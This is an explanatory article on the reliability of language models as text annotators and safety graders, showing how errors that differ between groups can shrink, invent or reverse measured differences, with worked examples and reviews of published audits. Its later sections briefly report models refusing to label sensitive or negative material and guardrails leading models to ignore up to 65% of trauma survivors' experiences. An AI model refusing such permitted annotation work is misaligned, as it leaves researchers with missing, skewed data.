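# Reliability of language models as annotators and graders when their errors correlate with the outcome being measured

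## How language models label and grade, and how their errors distort a result

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer or continue text a user gives it. Researchers now use LLMs as measuring instruments. Social scientists give a model texts and a codebook (the written rules for a category), and the model labels each text. AI developers and safety researchers give a model another model's answers, and it assigns them grades such as harmful or harmless.

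Researchers usually care less about any single label or grade than about a comparison, such as whether one group writes more hostile posts than another, or whether a new model gives dangerous answers less often than the old one. LLMs make mistakes, as human coders do, but the number of mistakes matters less for a comparison than how they are divided between the two sides. Mistakes that are equally common on both sides mostly make a real difference look smaller. If they are more common on one side, they can create a false difference, or hide or reverse a real one.

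### A labelling case and a grading case

*F\*\*\* You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) compared the two sides of American politics on the platform X during the 2024 presidential election. The dataset contained 261,501 posts and about 2.4 million direct replies, too many to read. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts into Democratic, Republican and unsure. The Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw, gave each post a score between 0 and 1. Republican-leaning posts scored as more toxic, with a p-value below one in a million.

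The difference was small, though. Cliff's delta, the chance that a random Republican post outscores a random Democratic one minus the chance of the reverse, was 0.014. Ignoring ties, the Republican post scores higher 50.7% of the time, and Singh and colleagues describe effects of this size as negligible. A difference that small could come from measurement error. On 384 posts that two people had also coded, GPT-4o-mini's party labels reached an average F1 score of about 0.73. (F1 combines the share of a category's posts that the model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right; 1 is perfect.) If the posts assigned to the wrong party are slightly more or less toxic than the rest, the measured difference changes, and with a quarter of a million posts almost any change will be statistically significant.

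The examples below use a simpler version of this design. An LLM marks each post as hostile or not, and a researcher compares the share of hostile posts in two groups of authors, A and B.

AI developers use language models as graders in their own safety tests. In the GPT-5 system card, the report on the model's tests published at release, OpenAI describes giving its models difficult conversations and having LLM-based graders check each answer. The metric, not_unsafe, records whether an answer avoids content that OpenAI's policy disallows. The system card compares gpt-5-thinking with the older model o3 by category. On the standard test, for example, the newer model scored slightly lower for personal data. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models still handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such comparisons support public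 statements about new models. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests.

When the requests are deliberate attacks, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of those requests for which the grading model labels the target model's output harmful. If the grader mistakes one model's long, cautious refusals for compliance more often than it mistakes another model's short refusals, part of the difference between the two models' rates comes from grading errors.

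### Counting the errors

An annotator assigns labels to texts, and here it is usually an LLM with a codebook or prompt. A judge is an LLM that grades another model's output. To count either one's mistakes, researchers need a reference label for the same item, which a human or an expert supplies. Reference labels also have errors, but the calculations in this section treat them as correct.

A set of 1,000 posts might contain 200 that are hostile according to the reference labels. An annotator that marks 180 of those 200 as hostile has a sensitivity of 0.90, which is the share of actual positives that it labels positive. If it also leaves 760 of the 800 non-hostile posts unmarked, it has a specificity of 0.95, which is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative. Youden's J is the sum of the two minus one, or 0.85 here. A perfect annotator has a J of 1. An annotator that marks every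 post as hostile has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, which is no better than chance.

Accuracy can mislead because it depends on how common the category is. An annotator that never marks anything as hostile is useless, yet it is right about 800 of these 1,000 posts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme case from safety grading, with 1,000 answers of which 83 broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and had a specificity of 0.85. A second caught 57% and had a specificity of 0.92. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most answers are harmless and it raises fewer false alarms. The first, which catches more violations, has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. J is the better guide for comparing models as long as the judge treats all the models alike.

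An annotator's errors are differential if, among items with the same true label, the error rate differs with the variable being compared, such as the author's group, the treatment or the graded model. For example, an annotator makes differential errors if it wrongly marks 5% of harmless posts by group A as hostile but 15% of those by group B. An annotator that misses hostile posts far more often than it wrongly marks harmless posts as hostile does not make differential errors, as long as each error rate is the same for both groups.

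### Equal error rates shrink a difference

The share of posts that the annotator marks as hostile has two parts: the hostile posts it catches and the harmless posts it marks by mistake. For any group g,

observed rate in g = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

with the sensitivity and specificity that hold for that group. In the example above, 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22. The annotator reports 22% where the truth is 20%.

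Labeling errors can make a single measured rate too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to judges that mark answers as correct. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the raw score is too high when the true share of correct answers is below 75% and too low when it is above. At 75%, false alarms and misses cancel out. For the hostility annotator they cancel at a true rate of one third, so it overstates hostility among authors whose true rate is lower and understates it among authors whose true rate is higher.

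It follows that a comparison shrinks. Suppose the true rates are 20% in one group and 30% in the other, and the annotator has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. It reports 22% and 30.5%. The true gap of 10 points has become 8.5, because

observed difference = J × true difference

and J is 0.85. As Collot and colleagues put it, the judge works as a linear filter. The direction of the difference survives (as long as J is above zero) and its size does not.

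The amount of shrinkage depends on the task. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, looked at three older GPT models that had labelled social media posts as offensive or not. Measured against human labels, the models missed between 34% and 42% of the offensive posts and wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the rest. That puts J between about 0.43 and 0.51, so a true gap of 10 points between two groups would appear as 4 or 5 points. To detect that gap, a study using these labels would need roughly four times as many posts, or more, as one with correct labels. Newer models may well do better.

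When ratings are on a scale, a constant error can leave the estimated relation with another variable nearly unchanged. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) simulates an annotator that scores everything exactly one point too high, and the estimated slope is 0.49 against a true 0.50. Random noise in the scores lowers the slope to 0.29. Yes/no labels can't all shift by the same amount. An annotator that labels posts hostile too readily changes only the negative ones, since the others are already positive, and so it always shrinks the measured difference between groups.

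### Unequal error rates can invent one

Now let the two groups be equally hostile, with a true rate of 20% each. The annotator catches 90% of hostile posts in both. Its specificity, however, is 0.95 for group A and 0.85 for group B, perhaps because authors in B use a blunt dialect or swear among friends. With 1,000 posts per group the counts are these:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 200 | 200 |
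| Hostile and marked as hostile | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless but marked as hostile | 40 | 120 |
| Total marked as hostile | 220 (22%) | 300 (30%) |
| Accuracy | 94% | 86% |

The researcher finds an 8-point gap between groups that do not differ, even though the labels are 90% accurate overall, which many researchers would consider good.

A significance test does not help, because it only checks whether sampling could explain the gap, and the observed rates really are unequal. The z statistic, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 4.1. A difference that large would arise by chance roughly once in 20,000 tries if the two observed rates were really equal. With 10,000 posts per group, z rises to about 12.9 and the confidence interval narrows around 8 points instead of zero, so more data makes the wrong result look more certain.

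For two groups with the same true rate, the false gap equals the true rate times the difference in sensitivity, plus the share of items outside the category times the difference in false-alarm rates. In this example, the 10-point difference in specificity creates a false gap of 8 points, while a 10-point difference in sensitivity would have created one of only 2. The rarer the category, the more a comparison depends on how the annotator treats items outside it. People who check an annotator for rare categories tend to ask whether it finds the rare cases. That matters, but differences in false-alarm rates matter more here.

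The same annotator can also hide or reverse a real difference. If the true rates were about 29% in A and 20% in B, the annotator would report 30% for both. If they were 25% and 20%, it would report about 26% and 30%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that B was more hostile.

Safety grading is vulnerable to this because harmful answers are often rare and the models being compared often produce them at similar rates. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and another to 4%. The judge catches 90% of each model's harmful answers, but wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless answers and 5% of the second's. It reports rates of 6.4% and 8.4%, so the safer model looks clearly worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in near-ties like this, a modest leftover bias is enough to reverse the ranking. It treats scoring one model and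 comparing two as separate tasks that need separate checks.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, ran a simulation that makes the trade-off between few errors and even errors concrete. They imagined a drug trial in which an annotator reads 10,000 patient records and marks whether each mentions an adverse reaction. The true effect of the drug, as a logistic regression coefficient, was 1.0. They then compared three annotators:

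| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in untreated | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in untreated | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels give the closest estimate of the drug's risk. The other two annotators are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

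That is a simulation, and Yang and Wang chose the error rates. They also used data from a real trial of a reading programme for 5,494 first- and second-graders, and had eight LLMs score the children's essays in place of the trained human raters. The estimated effect was positive with every model's scores, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 with the human scores. Random noise could explain some of the shortfall, since noisy scores lower any effect expressed in standard deviations, but it does not explain how the models ranked. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, gave a modest effect, and the model with the largest effect had a correlation of only 0.65. Agreement with humans on the average essay was a poor guide to how well a model measured the difference between treated and untreated children.

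Bisbee and Spirling are less worried, concluding that misclassification "is rarely going to overturn conclusions" and generally leads to moderate shrinkage. Their simulations support this for the case they start from, in which errors are unrelated to the outcome and the other variables. Their evidence on whether real LLM errors meet this condition is mixed. When they rechecked LLM labels of politicians' parties, the errors were nearly unrelated to the true party but were correlated with other outcomes, including how much US senators tweeted about Covid-19, an example they work through in their appendix. They also tell researchers to test for such correlations by obtaining reference labels for a sample of the texts, either by hand or from a state-of-the-art LLM. Their optimistic rule of thumb therefore seems safe only for studies that have already done this test.

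### What published studies check

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published from 2022 to late 2025 in eight flagship journals in political science, sociology, psychology and general behavioural science. They found 27 papers in which researchers prompted an LLM to measure a social concept, none of them in the three sociology journals. The 27 papers included 50 separate measurement tasks, 47 of which involved annotating or coding data. The set is small, but it is the complete first wave of such papers in those journals, and much later work will probably follow their example.

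The papers report no validation for 8 of the 50 tasks, and 5 of those 8 were used in a main analysis. In 39 tasks, researchers validated the LLM's labels by comparing them with an accepted measurement of the same concept, but these comparisons often had weaknesses. In 16 tasks, researchers used labels from another computer method, either alongside human labels or instead of them. Several papers with human labels did not report how well the humans agreed with each other. The usual measures were percentage agreement and correlation. Some validation samples were tiny, and one paper checked 50 of 68,000 posts.

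In the two-group example, a sample of 50 posts would be too small to reveal the difference in error rates. If the sample had 25 posts from each group, with 20 harmless posts in each, the annotator would on average make one false alarm in group A and three in group B, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researcher would see about 90% agreement and go ahead. A larger sample would be just as reassuring if the researcher computed only the overall figure, because differential error shows up only when errors are counted separately for each group.

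Desai and colleagues also found that researchers often did not define the concept they wanted labeled. In 29 tasks, the prompt gave only a word or short phrase for it. One prompt was "Is the following post offensive?", to be answered with a 1 or a 0, with no definition of "offensive". Bisbee and Spirling measured the error rates above on this task. Without a definition, whether banter in one community and sarcasm in another get the same label depends on the model.

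Missing labels can also distort a result. Some researchers dropped texts that triggered a content filter, and others repeated the request until the model produced a number. If one group writes more of the texts that models refuse to handle, dropping them removes hostile posts from that group and makes the group look less hostile than it is, even if every remaining label is correct.

Researchers were neglecting this problem before LLMs. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that had used earlier machine-learning classifiers on text. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% acknowledged that the classifier's mistakes might introduce measurement error, and only one study corrected for it.

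### The label as outcome and as predictor

So far the LLM's label, hostility, has been the outcome, and the group has come from another source. Researchers also use LLM labels to explain a different outcome, for example to test whether hostile posts attract more likes. Errors in the labels then distort the result in a different way. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, describe both cases for linear regression, the standard method for estimating how one variable changes with others.

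When the LLM's label is the outcome in a regression, the bias equals the result of running the same regression with the LLM's errors as the outcome. In the two-group example, the average error (label minus truth) is +2 points in A and +10 points in B, and the 8-point difference is the false gap. Errors can bias the comparison even if they average out to zero over the whole sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an LLM that rates one political group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount. Its mean error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups shifts by twice the average error in either group.

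When the label is the predictor, its errors can distort the result in two ways. One is shrinkage. The shrinkage factor, which replaces J, is the share of posts marked hostile that are hostile, plus the share of unmarked posts that are harmless, minus one. For an annotator with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, it is 0.79 when 20% of posts are hostile. It falls to 0.48 when only 5% are hostile, because about half of the posts marked hostile are then harmless. An annotator that is good enough to compare hostility between groups can therefore shrink the estimated effect of hostility on likes by about half.

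The other source of bias is a correlation between the errors and other causes of the outcome. Suppose an LLM tends to miss hostility in funny posts, and funny posts get more likes. It then labels some popular hostile posts as harmless, which makes hostility appear to earn fewer likes than it does. This bias can go in either direction and can be larger than the shrinkage.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues use one dataset to show that a classifier's errors can distort a regression whether its labels are the outcome or a predictor. They ran the Perspective toxicity classifier on 448,000 human-annotated comments from news sites. The classifier was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic somewhat more often when the writer mentioned a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation was only about 0.12. When toxicity was the outcome, the classifier's labels produced a small negative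 effect of likes on toxicity that the human labels do not show. When toxicity was a predictor of whether a comment discloses identity, the classifier's labels obscured a direct relation between likes and disclosure that the human labels do show.

Measurement error can exaggerate a result, though many researchers believe it can only make one more cautious. TeBlunthuis and colleagues trace that belief to a special case, a least-squares regression with a single predictor and purely random errors. The rule fails in logistic regression. It also fails when a second predictor is added, even if the errors are random, because the part of hostility's effect that the noisy label misses can appear as an effect of any other variable correlated with hostility.

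*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that ignoring annotation errors can bias results even when accuracy is above 90%. Ludwig and colleagues prove the stronger result that, however small the maximum error allowed in each label, some patterns of error within that limit still distort the estimate unless the limit is zero. A limit on the error does limit the bias, but only labels that match the reference everywhere are safe for every possible analysis. How often the distortion changes a published conclusion is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task and the model.

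### One model labels both variables

Because LLM labels cost little, researchers may be tempted to take both variables from the same model, for example by having it mark whether each text is hostile and whether it is populist. Both variables can then contain errors. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that most work on measurement error deals with errors in the predictor or the outcome, but not both.

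Suppose hostility and populism each occur in half of 1,000 texts and have nothing to do with each other, so that each of the four combinations has 250 texts. One text in five is emotive, full of capitals and exclamation marks, and emotive texts are spread evenly over the four combinations. The LLM labels all the calm texts correctly. In the emotive ones it marks both traits as present, whatever the text says. It then reports:

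| | Marked populist | Not marked populist |
|---|---|---|
| Marked hostile | 400 | 200 |
| Not marked hostile | 200 | 200 |

Each label is again 90% accurate, but two thirds of the texts marked populist are also marked hostile, compared with half of the other texts. The measured correlation is about 0.17, while the true correlation is 0. With 1,000 texts, a correlation of that size is far past the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

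The obvious check, comparing error rates between texts that are truly populist and texts that are not, misses this problem. The LLM wrongly marks 20% of non-hostile texts as hostile in both groups. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025), a guide to bias in causal studies, calls errors differential if the measurement of one variable depends on the true value of the other, and dependent if the errors in the two measurements are correlated. The errors here are dependent but not differential. To find them, a researcher needs reference labels for both traits on the same texts and has to check whether the mistakes coincide.

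Published designs come close to this. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) uses an automated pipeline to flag 15.2% of posts as toxic and an LLM to classify the same posts as left, right or in between from their text alone. Singh and colleagues used separate tools for toxicity and party, but they had GPT-4o-mini infer the party of people who replied to posts, using a prompt that lists "angry at Democrats" among the signs of a Republican, and the reverse for Democrats. They found that Republican replies to Democratic posts were more toxic than Democratic replies to the same posts, with a Cliff's delta of 0.162. Under Republican posts, Democratic replies were more toxic, with a delta of 0.193. Someone who replies angrily to a Democratic post is more likely to be labeled Republican, so some of that gap could appear even if both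 sides were equally rude.

The prompt also supplied the replier's profile text and listed policy positions and slogans as evidence, and each replier was assigned the party that most of their replies pointed to. These steps should dilute any effect of tone on the party labels. In the hand-checked sample, 96% of the Republican labels and 94% of the Democratic ones were right. That is reassuring about the labels in general, but the figures do not separate angry replies from mild ones, and the human coders may have relied on tone as well.

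The false correlation in the worked example disappears if humans label one of the two variables. When humans label populism, the LLM marks 60% of both the populist texts and the other texts as hostile, so the correlation is correctly zero. Asking the same LLM about the two traits in separate prompts does not remove the false correlation if exclamation marks still affect both answers. Using a second LLM for one of the traits does not remove it either if exclamation marks affect both models in the same way. This is a case of shared error, in which two annotators make the same mistake on the same item more often than independent annotators with the same accuracy would.

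## Finding where labelling errors may follow the people or topics studied

In the last example, the model's errors correlated with both traits because of exclamation marks. In a real dataset, the feature that misleads the model could be a dialect, a party's name or the tone of an article, and researchers can often guess which it will be before labelling anything. Several experiments and audits since 2023 have measured the effects of such features, which range from tiny to very large.

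### Who is speaking

An early warning came from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugee parents and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes, such as religious aspirations or low educational ambition, to each answer. Every prompt defined one code and gave four worked examples.

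Their bias test is simple enough to copy. For each code, the researchers measured the model's errors against the sociologists' labels and regressed those errors on family characteristics, including refugee status, income, assets, history of trauma, and the parent's sex, age and education. They then used an F-test to check whether these characteristics together predicted the errors better than chance would. The characteristics predicted the LLMs' errors on many of the 19 codes. The researchers also trained a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels. The characteristics predicted these classifiers' errors on only one code, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The small classifiers were also more accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.30 for either Llama.

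The errors changed which differences were statistically significant. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts did. With GPT-3.5's labels, the estimated difference was negative and not significant. GPT-3.5's labels also showed that parents had low ambitions significantly more often when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' labels do not support. Across all the codes, GPT-3.5 agreed with the sociologists on 91% of its labels, partly because most codes apply to few answers.

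An annotator can fail the F-test even if its errors are not differential. If it has the same error rates in both groups but the groups' true rates differ, its average error will differ between them. This is how shrinkage arises, and the test will detect it in a large enough sample. To distinguish this from differential error, a researcher has to run the test separately on the items that truly have the code and those that don't. Shrinkage can't explain a change of sign, though, so the example of low educational ambition suggests differential errors.

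The comparison with the small classifiers was also somewhat uneven. They learned from several hundred coded interviews, while the LLMs had only instructions and four examples per code. If the sociologists misread refugees in some consistent way, the classifiers would have learned to do the same and still passed the test. Translation may also have added to the LLMs' errors. They read machine translations into English, and the interviews in Rohingya had first been translated into Bengali, so some refugees' words were translated twice.

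These models are several generations old. Ashwin and colleagues kept their conclusion in the 2025 journal version, which lists Llama 3 among its keywords, but the best evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of study. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of texts that differed only in a clue to the speaker's identity, so any consistent difference in the labels comes from that clue.

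When the clue was a first name, the differences were mostly small. Models labelled people with typically Black names as aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often than people with typically White names. The gap for self-discipline was larger, at 6 points. Of 2,964 combinations of model, ethnic group and label, only 116 showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. However, the direction of the differences was consistent across models. For aggression, it was the same in 18 of the 19 models.

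Dialect had a much larger effect. Törnberg wrote 20 short, angry or frustrated messages in standard American English and again in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own regular grammar. On average, the models labelled the AAVE versions toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. For self-introductions, the share labelled professional in tone was 77 points lower in AAVE. Some human raters would probably also mark AAVE down for professional tone, and whether that counts as an error depends on the codebook. The toxicity gap is harder to defend because the two versions have the same meaning. It is also about as large as the false gap between groups A and B in the hostility example. The test used only a few texts, all written for the purpose and mostly confrontational, so the gap in ordinary posts could be smaller or larger.

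The way people speak can affect how LLMs score them even when nobody mentions their identity. *Invisible Filters* (2025) had LLMs score job interviews with 100 British and 100 Indian candidates. The Indian transcripts got lower scores even when anonymised, and the gap was related to sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. Swapping names within the Indian transcripts did not significantly change the scores. The candidates may also have differed in how well they answered, so some of the gap may not be error, but the result fits Törnberg's finding that the way people speak matters more than their names.

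A newer model still has trouble with some kinds of speech. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of interview answers with the median human rating and found strong agreement overall. The researchers then read the 40 cases with the largest disagreements. In 10 of them, the person gave an answer like "mm-hmm", and the model mostly scored these answers lower than people did. In 19, the person used unexplained terms from their own culture or job, such as a Marine's "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Because these cases were chosen for their large disagreements, they can't show how common such errors are, but they suggest where to look. These errors could affect a study that compares veterans with civilians, or talkative people with guarded ones.

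Two results look more favourable, though they concern the people who rate texts rather than those who write them. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used four datasets and three LLMs, and found that the best predictor of whether an LLM agreed with a human rater was how much the human raters disagreed among themselves about the text, not the rater's demographic group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) likewise found fairly even error rates across groups of raters in three datasets, although in one of them, with one kind of prompt, the LLM disagreed with 38% of Black raters' labels and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. These results are reassuring about the worry that LLMs adopt one group's opinions, but a comparison between groups of authors could still be biased. If one group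 writes more of the ambiguous texts, an LLM that errs mainly on ambiguous texts will err more often on that group's texts.

### A party's name in the text

Well before LLMs were used to code political texts, political scientists had found that a party's name sways human coders. In 2018 Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed anything that identified the party, and had ten people code each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. For each coder, they randomly added the name of one of four parties, or no name, to each statement. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might instead begin "We Greens stand for".

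*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Each model labelled every statement five times, once with each party's name and once without a name. The table gives the effect of each name in an ordered logistic regression that adjusts for the statement and the coder. A positive number means the name made a favourable label more likely.

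| Party named | Ten human coders | Four LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.92 | −2.93 |

All four party names significantly affected the LLMs' labels, but only the Greens and the Freedom Party significantly affected the human coders' labels. This contrast is clear for the Social Democrats, where the human estimate is zero. It is less clear for the People's Party, because the human estimate has a standard error of 0.21 and is compatible with an effect as large as the LLMs'.

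Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that party names affect LLMs' labels more than people's. This is less certain, because coefficients in a logistic regression grow when the answers have less random variation, and four models are likely to vary less than ten people. With the adjustment for each statement, the Greens' name raises the probability of a positive label by about 46 percentage points for LLMs and 22 for people. Without the adjustment, the increase for LLMs is 13.9 points.

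The Freedom Party's name lowered the probability of a positive label by 15.9 percentage points, and the same statements were labelled about 30 points more favourable to immigration under the Greens' name than under the Freedom Party's. A researcher who used such labels to compare the parties' positions would find a large gap even if their manifestos were identical. Running the model again would not reveal this bias, since the Llama models gave almost identical answers in ten runs.

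This may not always be a mistake. A vague promise of an "objective" policy may mean something different from the Freedom Party than from the Greens, and an expert might want to take that into account. But if they do, the label partly records what the annotator already believed about the party, so it can't serve as independent evidence of the party's position.

Human labels are a safe reference here only if the coders did not see the party's name. If they did, some of their errors will match the LLM's, and the LLM will look more accurate than it is. Agreement can also depend on the party. Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance) between GPT-4o and the human coders was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for statements with the Freedom Party's.

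### Tone, topic and learned definitions

Deleting names does not help if the model reacts to a property of the text itself, such as its tone. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) examined how much an article's sentiment towards a topic, such as warm or hostile coverage of Donald Trump, affects whether the article is labelled left, centre or right. The study used 9,830 news articles labelled by experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias. Chatterjee kept the articles and sentiment scores fixed and changed only the source of the ideology labels: the experts, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini with just a prompt (zero-shot), or GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned (trained further) on articles with expert labels.

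Six topics had a significant effect with all four sets of labels: Donald Trump, the Republican Party, healthcare, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and the Democratic Party. For each topic, the effect had the same sign in all four. Favourable coverage of Republicans went with labels further to the right, and favourable coverage of Democrats with labels further to the left. A researcher who only wanted to know whether such a relationship exists, and in which direction, would have reached the same answer with the cheap zero-shot labels as with the experts' labels.

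The size of the effect, however, differed between labellers. On a scale where left is 0 and right is 2, a one-standard-deviation rise in sentiment towards Trump moved the experts' labels 0.043 to the right and Llama's 0.106, about two and a half times as far. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's figure was 0.045, within 5% of the experts'. Random mistakes would normally have made the effect smaller, so the inflation suggests that the zero-shot models rely on sentiment more than the experts do, and that their errors therefore follow the variable under study. The usual accuracy score, F1, did not reveal this problem. Llama scored slightly higher than zero-shot GPT-4o-mini, but its effects were the most inflated of all.

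Llama 3.3 also produced the sentiment scores, though in separate sessions. Using one model to label both variables may partly explain the inflated effects, but it can't be the whole explanation, because zero-shot GPT-4o-mini inflated them too. The agreement on direction did not hold for the White House or defence, where only Llama's labels gave a significant effect, and its sign was the opposite of the others'.

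The benefit of fine-tuning is also uncertain. The version that Chatterjee published in conference proceedings in July 2026, which used only 1,265 articles, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The fine-tuned model showed significant effects for several groups of topics where the experts' labels showed none, and Chatterjee took this as a sign that fine-tuning had taught the model to use sentiment as a shortcut for judging ideology. The larger analysis deserves more weight because it has almost eight times as many articles, but both analyses rely on a single fine-tuned model.

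Models also have their own definitions of the categories they label. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine LLMs on five toxicity datasets and compared each model's own explanation of the concept with the dataset's official definition. Models labelled more accurately when the two were close. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes, and rarely those made with high confidence.

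This matters for comparisons because the right definition may differ between groups. "You are awful at this" may count as toxic in a multiplayer game but not in a study of hate speech. Suppose a researcher compares a gaming forum with a newspaper's comment section, using a codebook written for the study. If the model's learned idea of toxicity fits the codebook better for one kind of text than for the other, its error rates will differ between the two sites. The researcher can't detect this from the model's confidence scores, since the models in these tests were about as confident with an unsuitable definition as with the right one.

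### Safety training and sensitive labels

Developers train models to avoid causing offence, and that may affect how readily a model calls something hateful or says that a writer opposes abortion. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on tweets with human labels. The error rates with a plain prompt were:

| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
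|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr rarely labelled tweets as offensive, and its Youden's J on that task is only 0.24. Mistral and Qwen2.5 over-labelled hate speech, flagging more than half of the harmless tweets. On offensive language, however, the share of offensive tweets they missed was larger than the share of other tweets they wrongly flagged.

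All three models labelled fewer of the 280 tweets as opposed to abortion than humans had. The human figure was 67.5%, compared with 43.9% for both Mistral and Qwen2.5 and 27.9% for Zephyr. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its figure from 43.9% to 37.1%. Letting it reason before answering raised the figure from 43.9% to 53.9%. Neither change had a consistent effect across the three models.

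All three models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave quite differently. The three also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the audit can't show that safety training caused the errors, and Kotte does not say that it did. The audit does show that models of the same size can err in opposite directions on the same tweets.

Kotte did not compare groups of authors, but these errors can still distort comparisons between groups. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets in the hate speech task as hateful, which is the true rate, but only because its misses and false alarms cancel at that rate. With the same error rates, it would label about 33% of tweets as hateful for a group whose true rate is 20%, and 51% for a group whose true rate is 60%, so the labels would miss more than half of the real difference. Errors can also vary over time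 if a team changes models. If it labelled one year's tweets with Zephyr and the next year's with Mistral, hate speech would seem to rise from 43% to 75% even if what people wrote had not changed.

Efforts to make models fair can also bias labels in favour of minorities. In Törnberg's experiment, all 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names when the text was the same, by 7.6 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models against the best-known form of hiring discrimination and overcorrected. When dialect was the signal instead of a name, hireability ratings fell by 30 points for AAVE. A researcher who checked hiring labels only by swapping names would therefore conclude that the models favoured minorities.

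Some models avoid sensitive material. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used LLMs to code interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and reports that bias and badly designed guardrails led the models to ignore up to 65% of some people's experiences. If the models leave out the most from people who describe the worst violence, any comparison by severity of trauma is distorted. However, refusal rates don't always differ between the groups being compared. Google's Gemini models failed to give a usable answer to between a fifth and a quarter of Törnberg's dialect questions, mostly because they refused to apply negative labels, but Törnberg saw no sign that they refused more often for one dialect.

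### Knowing what happened next

An LLM that labels an old text may have learned from later texts what happened next. Economists call this look-ahead bias, and they worry about it because they often use the tone of company news to predict share prices. In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares soared. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that a model's training data probably include both the announcement and the next day's reports of the surge. If the model then labels the announcement as very good news, the label partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict.

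That paper measures the problem by leaving out the text. The researchers give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Any answer other than "unknown" must come from what the model learned in training about that company at that time. The check can be run before any labelling begins, and it would be easy to adapt to politicians or court cases.

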